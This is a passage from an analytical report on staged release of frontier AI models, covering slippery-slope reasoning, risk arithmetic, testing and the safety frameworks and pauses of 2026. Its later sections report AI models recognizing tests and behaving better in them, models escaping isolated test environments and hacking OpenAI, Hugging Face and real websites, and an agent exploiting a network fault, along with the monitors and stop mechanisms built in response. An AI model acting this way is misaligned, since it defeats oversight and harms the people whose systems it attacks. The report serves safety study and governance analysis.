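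That second version is the ancient paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, so after repeating this it seems that a single grain must be a heap too. The conclusion doesn't follow, because two things can be clearly different even if nobody can say exactly where one becomes the other. Lister gives the example of a jury of six, which is hardly different from a jury of five, yet a legal system can set the minimum at six and keep it there. Similarly, no particular score on a hacking test marks the point at which a model becomes too dangerous to sell, but a developer can still choose a reasonable score and stick to it.

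The causal form of the argument is a prediction about what people will do. It can be correct even when there is a good line between A and B, because the people who make the later decision may ignore it. Volokh therefore asks whether others are likely to draw that line, rather than whether someone could.

In an example Lister takes from American law, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on the use of contraceptives by married couples in 1965, and three justices denied that the ruling had any broader implications. In 1972 the Court relied on that ruling to extend the right to unmarried couples, and it later cited the same case when it struck down laws against gay sex. Many people are glad of these results, so a slippery slope can lead somewhere good. But the Court might have reached them anyway as attitudes to sex changed. The evidence from AI has the same problem. Even if people cited an earlier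 step when they chose a later one, they might have taken the later one anyway.

### How could one release lead to the next?

A first step can make a later one cheaper. Volokh imagines a vote on street cameras in which 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want plain cameras whose tapes the police soon erase, and 60% want cameras with face recognition and permanent records. In each of the last two groups, three in ten voters object to the price. The full system would get 42% and fail, while plain cameras get 56% and pass. Once the city has paid for the cameras, the objection to the price disappears, and face recognition passes with 60%. Nobody has changed their mind about surveillance, but the voters who wanted only plain cameras have helped bring about the face recognition they opposed.

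In AI, the equivalent of the cameras could be data centers, a sales force or a system for screening requests. A company that has built these for one model can release its successor more cheaply. Revenue could have a similar effect, since sales of one model help pay for training the next. How much difference this makes is conjecture. A company with eager investors might train the successor on the same schedule without the sales, in which case withholding the first model would not delay the second.

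Experience with one step also makes the next easier. Volokh points out that voters may trust a government with a large program once it has run a small one well, so people who oppose the large program have a reason to oppose the small one too. Anthropic likewise said that lessons from the safeguards on Opus 4.7 would help it work toward a broad release of Mythos-class models. Most people would count those lessons as a benefit of staged release, but for someone who thinks that no company should release such models, they removed a useful obstacle to release.

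There is better evidence that developers can build on each other's releases. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by further training the base model of GLM-5.2, and other groups could try the same because the weights of GLM-5.2 were public. Anthropic took distillation seriously enough to build classifiers against it. These examples show that a release can help others make the next model, but not how much time it saves them.

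A first step may also change what people find acceptable. Most people have no time to study most policies, so they may reasonably take legality as a sign that experts found something sound. Volokh expects this effect to be strongest when a subject is complicated, few people have firm views on it, and the public trusts the institution that decided. A new option can also make an existing one seem moderate. In an experiment he describes, half of the participants thought a mid-level camera was a better deal than a cheap one. When another group could also choose an expensive camera, they preferred the mid-level one to the cheap one by more than two and a half to one.

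People can also draw the wrong lesson from a first step. If a release passes without a visible attack, they may credit the safeguards when attackers had not tried. Volokh advises asking whether the people who evaluate the first step are impartial. A company that plans to sell the next model is not an impartial evaluator.

AI is complicated enough for this mechanism to work, but the claim that the public gets used to each model and then accepts a more dangerous one is mostly conjecture. Developers have not become steadily less cautious as they have grown familiar with AI. They restricted their language models more often after GPT-2, and several held back their strongest models in 2026.

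Small changes can add up because few people object to any one of them. Voters save their attention for big questions, people don't want to look like extremists over a minor one, and journalists would rather cover something new than another step in a series. Volokh accepts that a string of small changes sometimes provokes more opposition than a single large one.

New versions of a model form a natural series of small changes. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with less staging than the first Astra, which could reflect growing tolerance of risk or sensible learning from the earlier release. The release dates alone don't show which.

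A weak rule can lead to a harsher one when people break it. Volokh imagines a country considering a marijuana ban, where changing a law takes 55% of the vote. A strictly enforced ban would fail with 50%, but a lightly enforced one passes with 60%. Many people then break it, and some voters who had opposed any ban dislike widespread lawbreaking even more. Strict enforcement now passes with 60%, while repeal gets only 50%.

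With AI, this mechanism probably leads to closer control of users more often than to wider release. For example, Anthropic added a stricter classifier to Fable 5 after the Amazon researchers got around some of its safeguards. But control doesn't always tighten, and Anthropic later loosened its rule on keeping customers' data.

Momentum depends on how strong a movement appears. When a movement wins one vote, legislators who were afraid to support it may decide it will win the next. After the House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, a gun control measure, in 1991, one supporter said the gun lobby had lost its "aura of invincibility". Volokh also describes how a first step can create a group with an interest in the second. A legal marijuana industry, for example, would have the money to lobby for the right to advertise. Businesses that depend on current models might likewise lobby against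 limits on future ones, though this is conjecture.

When a company releases a powerful model without being punished, its rivals learn that they could do the same, and there is written evidence that they may respond. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes another framework's argument that a release probably adds little risk if similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public. One company's release can therefore change what another company's rules allow. These provisions do not show that any company has lowered its safeguards for this reason.

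*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, warns that such clauses could lower standards suddenly, if one company's defection leads many others to weaken their protections at once, or gradually, through small increases in risk that go unnoticed. But companies also seem to copy caution, as the spread of early access for defenders suggests, so a decision to withhold a model can set an example.

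### How vague rules slide

Careful people who follow their own precedents can still end up approving something they would never have chosen. Rizzo and Whitman imagine a scale from 0, the clearest case against an action, to 1, the clearest case for it. Decision-makers treat two cases alike if they are less than 0.1 apart. They approve a case at 0.95, which is plainly right. They then approve a case at 0.90 because it is similar, then one at 0.85, and so on down to 0.10, which they should have refused.

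Each comparison was correct, but if x resembles y and y resembles z, x may still be quite unlike z. The direction of the slide depends on where it begins. If the first decision had been a refusal near 0, the same habit would have led people to refuse things they should have approved. A developer that compares each model only with its predecessor can end up releasing models it should hold back, or holding back models it should release.

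Rizzo and Whitman argue that slides become more likely when decision-makers disagree about what a rule is for, or when their profession puts few limits on how they may justify a decision. Vague wording, such as OpenAI's standard that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" severe harm, also makes slides more likely. A clearly worded rule can still be hard to apply if what it refers to is hard to measure. OpenAI's Critical threshold is fairly precise, yet after warning that it could not rule out this level for Astra, OpenAI took more than three weeks to confirm that the model had reached it.

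When measurements of a model's capabilities are uncertain, pressure can influence how a company interprets them. In Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety framework, describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgments under this pressure, but his account is still good evidence that the incentive exists, since he saw the process from inside the company.

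Sympathetic exceptions can also weaken a rule. A judge who feels sorry for a debtor may hesitate to make the first exception to a strict contract rule because it would look like favoritism, but once it is made, the next judge can cite it. Access to Anthropic's restricted models grew in a somewhat similar way, and each new group had a good case for being included. But Anthropic had hoped from the start to offer such abilities widely, so the growth was probably planned.

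Separate approvals can combine into something that hardly anyone wanted. In another of Rizzo and Whitman's examples, 51% of voters support more generous welfare. A different 51% then support adding tighter immigration rules, although 98% would have preferred the original policies to the combination. A company could make the same mistake by approving a stronger model because its filters are strict, and later loosening the filters because they annoy honest users. It might never have approved the stronger model with the looser filters. The company example is conjecture, but this kind of mistake is a particular danger when a developer stages features and safeguards separately.

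A legislature can keep a limit from shifting in several ways. It can choose a fixed number, even if it is somewhat arbitrary, such as an IQ below which courts may not sentence a murderer to death. It can put the burden of proof on anyone who wants an exception. It can also make the rule hard to change. The US Constitution protects the voting age of 18, for example, so a simple majority cannot shift it by a month or two.

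None of these methods is foolproof, because people who lose an argument about how to apply a rule can then argue for changing it. A company whose model crosses its threshold can change the threshold or the response it requires. *Silent Revision* (2026) records that one developer changed its response to a high risk from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

### When does withholding pay?

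A developer can compare the two choices with four numbers. Let b be the net benefit of the step, leaving out the later harm, and let L be the loss if that harm occurs. Let p1 be the chance of the harm if the developer takes the step, and p0 the chance if it does not. Release is then worth b − p1 × L, and withholding is worth −p0 × L. Withholding is better when:

(p1 − p0) × L > b

Suppose the benefit is 10 and the loss is 1,000, in the same units, and the chance of the later harm after release is 5%.

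| Chance of harm with the step (p1) | Chance without it (p0) | Extra expected loss | Benefit (b) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 0.5% × 1,000 = 5 | 10 | Release |
| 5% | 2% | 3% × 1,000 = 30 | 10 | Withhold |

The choice changes at a p0 of 4%. Only the part of the danger that withholding removes counts against release. In the first case, nine-tenths of the danger would remain even if the developer withheld the model. Multiplying the whole 5% by 1,000, which gives 50, would include that remaining danger and make release look reckless in both cases.

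Nobody can measure these chances precisely, and a developer could easily mistake a difference of half a percentage point for a difference of three points. Still, the test helps identify what people disagree about. Someone who says the later harm would be terrible is talking about L, and someone who says it is coming anyway is talking about p0.

Long chains of events deserve particular suspicion. If B would follow only after five events, each with a 70% chance once the previous one has happened, B has about a 17% chance (0.7^5). Refusing a step can also make the harm more likely. Volokh notes that opponents who block a modest proposal may provoke a backlash that produces the extreme one. Similarly, if a company withheld a useful model and its customers moved to a rival with weaker safeguards, B could be more likely than if the company had released the model (p0 > p1).

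The calculation changes if someone may stop the later step. Suppose that 5% and 2% are now the chances that somebody attempts it, that a regulator or a company's board blocks the attempt with probability c, and that the loss follows if the attempt succeeds. The extra expected loss falls from 30 to 30 × (1 − c), so withholding is better only if c is below two-thirds. If attempts are blocked 80% of the time, the extra expected loss is 6 and release is better.

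But the first step may weaken the later check, for example by changing attitudes or by giving an industry more influence. Suppose the check works 80% of the time if the developer withholds the model but only 50% of the time if it releases the model. The chance of harm is then 2.5% if the model is released (half of 5%) and 0.4% if it is withheld (a fifth of 2%). The difference of 2.1 points amounts to an expected loss of 21, so withholding is better again. A developer that relies on a later check should ask whether the check will still work after the release.

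Withholding a model also gives up what people would have learned from its release. Lister treats this as a serious objection to refusing policies on slippery slope grounds. If the lessons were worth 25 in the original example, the total benefit would rise from 10 to 35 and outweigh the extra loss of 30. When a lesson's only value is that it helps prevent the later harm, it should be counted by lowering p1, and adding it to b as well would count it twice.

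A company may weigh gains and losses honestly and still make the wrong decision for everyone else, because it receives the revenue while much of the loss would fall on other people.

### Ten acceptable steps

Risks can also build up across a series of releases even if no release makes the next more likely. Suppose a developer may release any model that adds no more than 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of some serious harm, while society would accept a total increase of 5 points. If the developer releases ten models that each add 0.8 points, every release is within the developer's limit, but the total increase is 8 points.

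| Release | Added by this model | Added since the start | Within the 1-point limit? | Within the 5-point limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.8 | 0.8 | Yes | Yes |
| 6th | 0.8 | 4.8 | Yes | Yes |
| 7th | 0.8 | 5.6 | Yes | No |
| 10th | 0.8 | 8.0 | Yes | No |

Every release passes the developer's test, but the total exceeds society's limit at the seventh. Simple addition slightly overstates the total, because more than one model could cause the harm in the same year. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses the more exact method of adding hazard rates, which measure the chance that something happens in a given period if it has not happened yet. A total hazard of H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H). Ten hazards of 0.008 a year add up to 0.08, which gives a chance of about 7.7%.

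Risk also builds up over time. In the paper's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for an irreversible loss of human control over AI becomes a probability of about 11% over a year. A model that stays in use can therefore keep adding to the total risk even if nobody releases another one.

The total risk is lower if the risks from earlier releases fade. A company can retire a hosted model, and defenders can repair the flaws that an older model would find. Copies of released weights remain, but they become less dangerous as defenses improve.

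Accumulated risk is not always a reason to stop, either. If each of the ten releases is expected to do more good than harm, so are all ten together. Accumulation becomes a problem if the harm grows faster than the number of releases, perhaps because software maintainers can handle two waves of newly found flaws a year but not ten. It is also a problem if there is a level of total risk that nobody should impose on others, whatever the benefits.

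People can miss the total increase if they compare each model only with those already available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models already available. In the example, the tenth model is 0.8 points above the newer baseline and 8 points above the older one. The paper found that developers do not consistently specify which baseline they use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a similar choice between fixed historical standards and marginal risk in its *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025).

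Older industries with serious hazards tend to use fixed limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites British nuclear power, where a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. An operator can't meet such a limit by showing that its new plant is only slightly more dangerous than the last one. The paper warns that if the baseline for comparison keeps shifting, the total risk from AI could rise without anyone detecting it.

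Tse and colleagues propose basing the scrutiny of an open-weight model on how it compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them would need only lighter measures. This concentrates effort on new dangers. But as the best closed models improve, a model with the same abilities would qualify for lighter and lighter checks, even if the world had become no better at coping with it.

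Comparing a model with existing ones is still the right way to make a single release decision, because withholding one model does not remove the others. Developers and regulators also need a fixed baseline to judge where the whole series of releases is heading.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a larger claim about accumulation, arguing that many modest harms from AI could gradually converge and cause an irreversible collapse of society. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such gradual scenarios and calls them rather unlikely. Even if the criticism is right, it does not affect the example of the ten releases, because adding up the chances of one serious harm does not require a theory of how different harms would combine to bring down a society.

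### Could people simply refuse the later step?

If A is good and B is bad, it seems that people should take A now and refuse B later. Expecting them to fail seems to treat them as unable to stop. Rizzo and Whitman reply that people will still be free to refuse B, but A may have made refusing harder or the arguments for B more persuasive. Volokh adds that the people who take A may not be the ones who decide about B, so a voter who trusts her own judgment can still worry about how others will vote.

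The objection that a developer can take the first step and still refuse the second is stronger when one company controls both. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra in August 2026, which shows that a developer can stop for a while even with a valuable model almost ready. The objection is weaker when the first step lets other people take the second. A company that publishes a model's weights can decide not to build a more dangerous version, but it can't stop everyone who has a copy from building one.

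A related objection is that if the later harm is foreseeable, the first step was never attractive. Rizzo and Whitman answer that anyone who raises this objection has already accepted the slippery slope argument. Decision-makers often overlook distant consequences, and a slippery slope argument can bring them to their attention.

Another objection is that people in the future will know more, so today's fears should not bind them. This has some force with AI, because OpenAI's worries about GPT-2 now look excessive. But an earlier decision can create bad circumstances in which a later one is reasonable. If a rival has already released a dangerous model, a company may sensibly release a similar one to help defenders, and everyone may still wish that neither existed.

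### Does the argument prove too much?

Almost any useful decision could lead to something terrible. Creating a police force may lead to arming it, and Volokh notes that some countries have gone from there to a police state, yet hardly anyone thinks a country should have no police. A developer that refused every step that could conceivably lead to harm would never have released even the smallest GPT-2. The same argument applies to withholding today's model, which could be the first step toward a world in which a few companies and governments keep the best AI for themselves.

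Volokh accepts that fear of later steps can block good ones, and calls this the slippery slope inefficiency. Most people may think step A is a good idea, but it fails because some of them fear it will lead to step B. His remedy is to make B less likely so that people can safely support A. For instance, a constitutional right to own guns could make gun owners more willing to accept registration, because they would have less reason to expect confiscation. A reliable limit on dangerous AI releases could similarly make harmless releases easier to accept.

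Volokh also defends two rules of thumb for people who can't investigate every proposal. They may oppose even small changes unless the benefits are large, and they may be suspicious of a modest proposal from a group that openly wants a much bigger change. The second rule is a poor guide for deciding which AI releases to withhold, because it would cover nearly all of them, since developers generally intend to build something stronger next.

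Lister thinks such rules could do real damage if many people followed them. People often misjudge distant effects, so they would reject good compromises for fear of slippery slopes that do not exist. They would also see occasional allies as permanent opponents. Two people who agree about A and disagree about B can work together on A, but not if one believes that A leads to B.

He therefore proposes a presumption against slippery slope arguments, which someone can overcome by meeting three conditions. They must plausibly explain how A would lead to B. The harm of B and how much more likely A makes it must together outweigh the value of A by a good margin. There must also be no practical way to reduce the danger other than refusing A.

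These conditions seem right for AI releases. The last would rule out many arguments for withholding a hosted model, because the developer can often restrict a feature or delay wider access instead. Arguments for withholding an open-weight model meet it more easily, since the developer has few such options once people have downloaded the model.

### What if rivals take the step anyway?

If a rival will cause the same harm whatever the developer does, p0 equals p1 and withholding the model gains nothing. This is a good objection when its premise is true, but developers have a strong incentive to believe that premise. It also requires the rival to decide independently of the developer, beyond merely having a similar model. Some clauses in companies' safety frameworks suggest that a rival's decision might depend on the developer's.

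Another release may add to the harm even when a rival already has a similar model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* points out that accidents, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, probably increase with the number of users. If a second company weakens its safeguards because the first did, it exposes its own customers to these accidents too.

The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* objects that with only three to ten leading developers, one developer should account for at least a tenth of the total risk. This is roughly right for small, separate risks. If three developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the total is about 3%, and stopping one of them removes about a third of it. But if each has an 80% chance, the total is 99.2%, and stopping one only lowers it to 96%. One developer's restraint then achieves very little, even though the danger is far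 greater.

The same post's better point is that such reasoning is anti-cooperative. If every company says the others would go ahead anyway, each can be right that its own influence is small, while together they create a risk none of them would accept. Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to think about the whole field addresses this problem, but only if companies can coordinate.

The objection also tends to assume that the main danger is letting a less careful rival get ahead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, could lead to catastrophe by several independent routes, including misuse and the gradual accumulation of harms. Solving the technical problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend would remove only one of these routes, and companies would still have cut back on other precautions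 to win the race. A careful company that releases a model to stay ahead may therefore reduce the danger from its rival while adding to other dangers.

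## What is checked between stages, and do developers stop?

Before a model moves to its next stage, its developer tests what it can do, how it behaves when it works alone, and how well the safeguards hold. After release, the developer also watches what people do with it. Someone at the company then decides whether the results are good enough to continue. Developers stopped some work in 2026, mostly after something had gone wrong, and only for days or weeks.

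### What do developers test?

Capability tests measure the most a model can do. Testers often switch off the model's outer safeguards and give it tools, because a determined attacker might do the same. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test by a security company in which models looked for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The table shows how often each model succeeded.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
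|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra was clearly stronger than its predecessor. But GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the easy, medium and hard tasks, and Astra did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones, so the labels seem to be a poor guide to how difficult a task is for a model. Developers may therefore be wrong to expect a model to master the easy tasks before it can do any hard ones.

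A model can do harm that no user asked for, so developers also test how it behaves. OpenAI described its tests on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) summarized in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*. Before employees can use a new model in their daily work, OpenAI checks it for particular failures, such as getting around a security restriction. It also replays past programming jobs to see how the model tends to behave.

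OpenAI also tests how easy the model is to monitor. A model that writes out a plan to cheat in its reasoning is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it. This kind of monitoring is limited because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real goals, according to research cited in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), including work by Anthropic.

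Tests of a model's behavior can miss whole types of failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving a limited number of employees a model trained for long tasks. The model's persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions, and it failed in ways that the tests before internal use had not caught. OpenAI suspended access and used the failures to build new tests.

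Outsiders may find still other problems. On September 28, more than three weeks after the release of GPT-6 Astra, the UK's AISI reported that the model carried out simulated supply-chain attacks without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models. In such attacks, an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. At the launch, OpenAI had written that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. Both findings can be true because they concern different situations, but together they are less reassuring than OpenAI's alone.

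Developers also test the safeguards themselves. Anthropic (2026) describes a layered design that checks who the user is, screens requests and answers in real time, and later reanalyzes suspicious ones. A small, cheap model can do the first screening and pass doubtful cases to a stronger one. To find weaknesses, a company can pay outsiders to attack the safeguards, attack them with its own staff and software, or try the safeguards on a weaker model first, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.7. Anthropic aims to have an internal team that finds jailbreaks better than all its bug bounty participants combined. For now, its safeguards probably depend a good deal on what outsiders happen to find.

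### AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

The company that runs these tests also wants to sell the model, so independent results carry extra weight. AISI published one such result on December 1, 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which a model can attempt a complete attack. AISI has explained that experts usually build a range around a series of weaknesses that lead from the first point of access to the final target. For Zero Energy, AISI strengthened the network's defenses and did not deliberately plant a way in, so the models had to do original security research.

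Both models took over the network without human help in every run that finished. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's smaller, weakly defended network, the 32-step one that AISI later used to test Kimi K3. AISI reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. With only ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Still, models went from occasional success on an easy network to reliable success on a hard one in less than eight months.

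The December test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The public version of GPT-6 Astra also refuses to write exploits. The test therefore measured what the models can do in favorable conditions, which is the right basis for deciding how much protection they need.

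AISI concluded that its findings supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical for cybersecurity. This is a useful check on OpenAI's judgment of its own product. But AISI published this conclusion almost three months after the release of GPT-6 Astra and two weeks after that of GPT-6.2 Astra, so the public could not consider it before either release.

### Why do good results prove less than they used to?

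A test stops being informative once nearly every new model passes it. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it could no longer make a strong case that a given model's risk was low. Passing did not prove that the risk was high either, since knowing about a pathogen is different from being able to produce one. Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end.

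Tests of a model's ability to do AI research have a similar problem. On February 10, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating this work, but said that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also says that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

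Some tests, such as Irregular's elite tasks, still leave room for improvement. But Astra solved 20 of Irregular's 22 short, well-defined tasks at least once, so this set will be of little use for measuring its successors.

A model may also recognize a test and behave better than it would elsewhere. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of real tasks, recognizes four out of five tests, and never breaks the rule in a test it recognizes. It would then break the rule in only 2% of tests (a fifth of 10%). More tests of the same kind would not correct this, because they would only make the 2% estimate more precise.

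In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic argued that a model's awareness of being tested only partly undermines behavioral tests. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks it could undermine them quite a bit, and more so if the model is dangerous. His objection seems right, because a model with harmful goals would have the most to gain from behaving well in tests. Anthropic can still learn from watching a model in ordinary internal use, where the model has less reason to suspect a test.

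A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as a test. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic accidentally gave Claude models internet access during cybersecurity tests that should have been closed, and that some of the models broke into real systems. By thezvi's count, the models had this access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old records. Its past monitoring is therefore not enough evidence for its claim that it would notice serious misbehavior in the future.

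### Watching what people do after release

Once a model is public, its developer can look for misuse that the filters did not stop. OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to find users who are attacking computer systems, working on biological weapons or copying its models. It also looks for cases where the model itself misbehaved. These investigations are slower than blocking a request, but they can combine evidence from several accounts, according to 日本時事新聞.

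Anthropic introduced its rule of keeping traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days so that investigators would have records to study. A request to check a server for weaknesses may look like ordinary security work unless earlier records show that the user has spent two weeks collecting information about a hospital that never hired them. In April, two months before it introduced the rule, Anthropic completed an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards.

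Stored data can leak, and some businesses have promised their clients that nobody else will keep their information. Anthropic and OpenAI both exempt some customers from data storage. The filters still work for those customers, but the companies are less able to investigate later. The exemption may be reasonable, because a business that has passed the company's checks is probably less likely to attack anyone than an anonymous user.

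OpenAI says it investigates every safeguard failure, whether or not it caused harm, and publishes its findings where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose publishing an incident, and the company's internal Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. Outsiders therefore learn more than they would if only managers could propose publication, but OpenAI still decides what to publish.

### How does a result become a decision?

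A safety framework should settle in advance what a company will do if a test gives a worrying result. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the High threshold in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release. At the Critical threshold, it needs them during development too.

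At OpenAI, staff write one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group reviews both, estimates the remaining risk and advises the company's leaders on whether to release the model, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The leaders decide, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

A Critical rating does not forbid a release. OpenAI released Astra two days after giving it that rating. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't specify how certain the company must be that safeguards work. The Astra decision supports this criticism, since OpenAI followed its own procedure, but nobody outside the company could have used the framework to predict the decision.

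Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, sets four thresholds. The first covers AI that helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, and the second covers AI that replaces the rare experts who could design new ones. The third covers AI with enough access and independence to sabotage important work, especially inside AI companies. The fourth covers AI that automates research.

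None of the policy's four capability thresholds covers hacking, so Anthropic went further than they required when it withheld Mythos Preview in April because of the model's hacking skills. thezvi finds it odd that the company still leaves cybersecurity out of the main dangers it assesses. The omission means the policy offers little guidance on Anthropic's best-known decision to restrict a model.

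The threshold for automated research matters most in deciding whether Anthropic has to slow down. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold crossed if AI progress doubled in speed, probably because of automated research, so that two years' progress took one. For example, if developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make it three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. At twice that speed, the gain in a year would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

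In July, Anthropic specified that the second condition would not apply if AI tools merely made up for a slowdown from other causes. Two months later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build its successors. That may still be well short of double speed, but it is close enough to the threshold that an outside measurement would be valuable. METR independently assessed the acceleration at Anthropic in October.

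Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and whether the benefits justify them. The chief executive and a designated staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's mission. If the case for continuing depends heavily on the argument that competitors create similar risks anyway, the board and the Trust must approve the report.

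The reports can also cover unreleased models, and the August report included one that Anthropic uses only internally. According to thezvi, it scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. A model withheld from the public can still speed up work on the next one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with American and European laws, covers internal models only when they could get around human oversight.

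The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets thresholds called "critical capability levels". Before releasing a model that reaches one, the company reviews a detailed argument for the model's safety. It also planned to conduct such a review before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

All three companies judge their own results under these frameworks, and they can change the rules. thezvi expects them to adjust a threshold if a model crosses it but seems harmless, and to act cautiously if a model seems dangerous but is technically below it. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made what look like good release decisions this way. He would still like companies to keep to their thresholds when it is inconvenient, because people in a hurry to release a model can find reasons why a rule shouldn't apply. In 2026 the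 decisions were often more careful than the rules required, but outsiders had no way to count on that, which supports both of his points.

### OpenAI's pauses

The incident that most changed OpenAI's practice began during its internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026. The models being tested escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

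The main model involved was a research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents that were supposed to work separately used a shared internal service to exchange messages and reach the internet. On July 4 the service became unstable and stopped working. OpenAI began treating this as a security incident the next day and later called it a "warning shot".

OpenAI had no plans to release this model, so no rule that applies only at release could have prevented the attack. Staged release protects the public from harm by a model's users, and the company needs other safeguards to protect the public during its own experiments.

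OpenAI stopped or suspended work at least five times during the summer and autumn.

| When in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| By July 20 | Employees' access to a model for long tasks | Failures that earlier tests had missed |
| July | Research runs in which its top models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face incident |
| From August 7 | Work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | A possible Critical rating |
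| Announced August 18 | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities |
| September 20 to October 1 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training gained limited internet access |

OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had used the two weeks to strengthen and attack-test its research systems and to monitor more of them. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at the time, while the company looked for evidence of good behavior in smaller runs.

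Before July, OpenAI had not monitored every training run in which a model used tools. Under its new system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token. They pass anything suspicious to more thorough AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes. Staff were to pause the work if they could not confirm within another 30 minutes that a serious alert was a false alarm. The monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covered, a substantial amount for a company short of computing capacity.

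On September 20, an agent whose training task involved searching found a fault in its environment's network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began examining the alert three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the work after two and a half hours. Detection was clearly better than in July, but if the August rule covered this alert, the stop came well over an hour late. OpenAI then paused its most capable models for 11 days while it investigated, and added two independent layers of barriers.

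OpenAI has since moved frontier training to systems with no internet connection. If a monitor finds that a model has reached the internet anyway, the system stops the job automatically. OpenAI can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and output stops if the central control system fails. The automatic stop is probably the more important change, because a faster manual stop would have saved little time in September if people were still deciding whether to use it.

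OpenAI now requires a safety review of a model and its safeguards before employees can use the model in their ordinary work, and another before public release. At the employee stage, the model gains access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, so OpenAI can no longer rely mainly on isolation and depends more on the model's good behavior and on monitoring. Some proposals would add a fixed waiting period before employees get access.

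OpenAI also wants to require written safety arguments before it continues a major training run. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". A safety case is a structured argument from evidence, like those used for aircraft. OpenAI was still working on a framework for them, and until it has one, it is hard to tell which results would be bad enough to stop a run.

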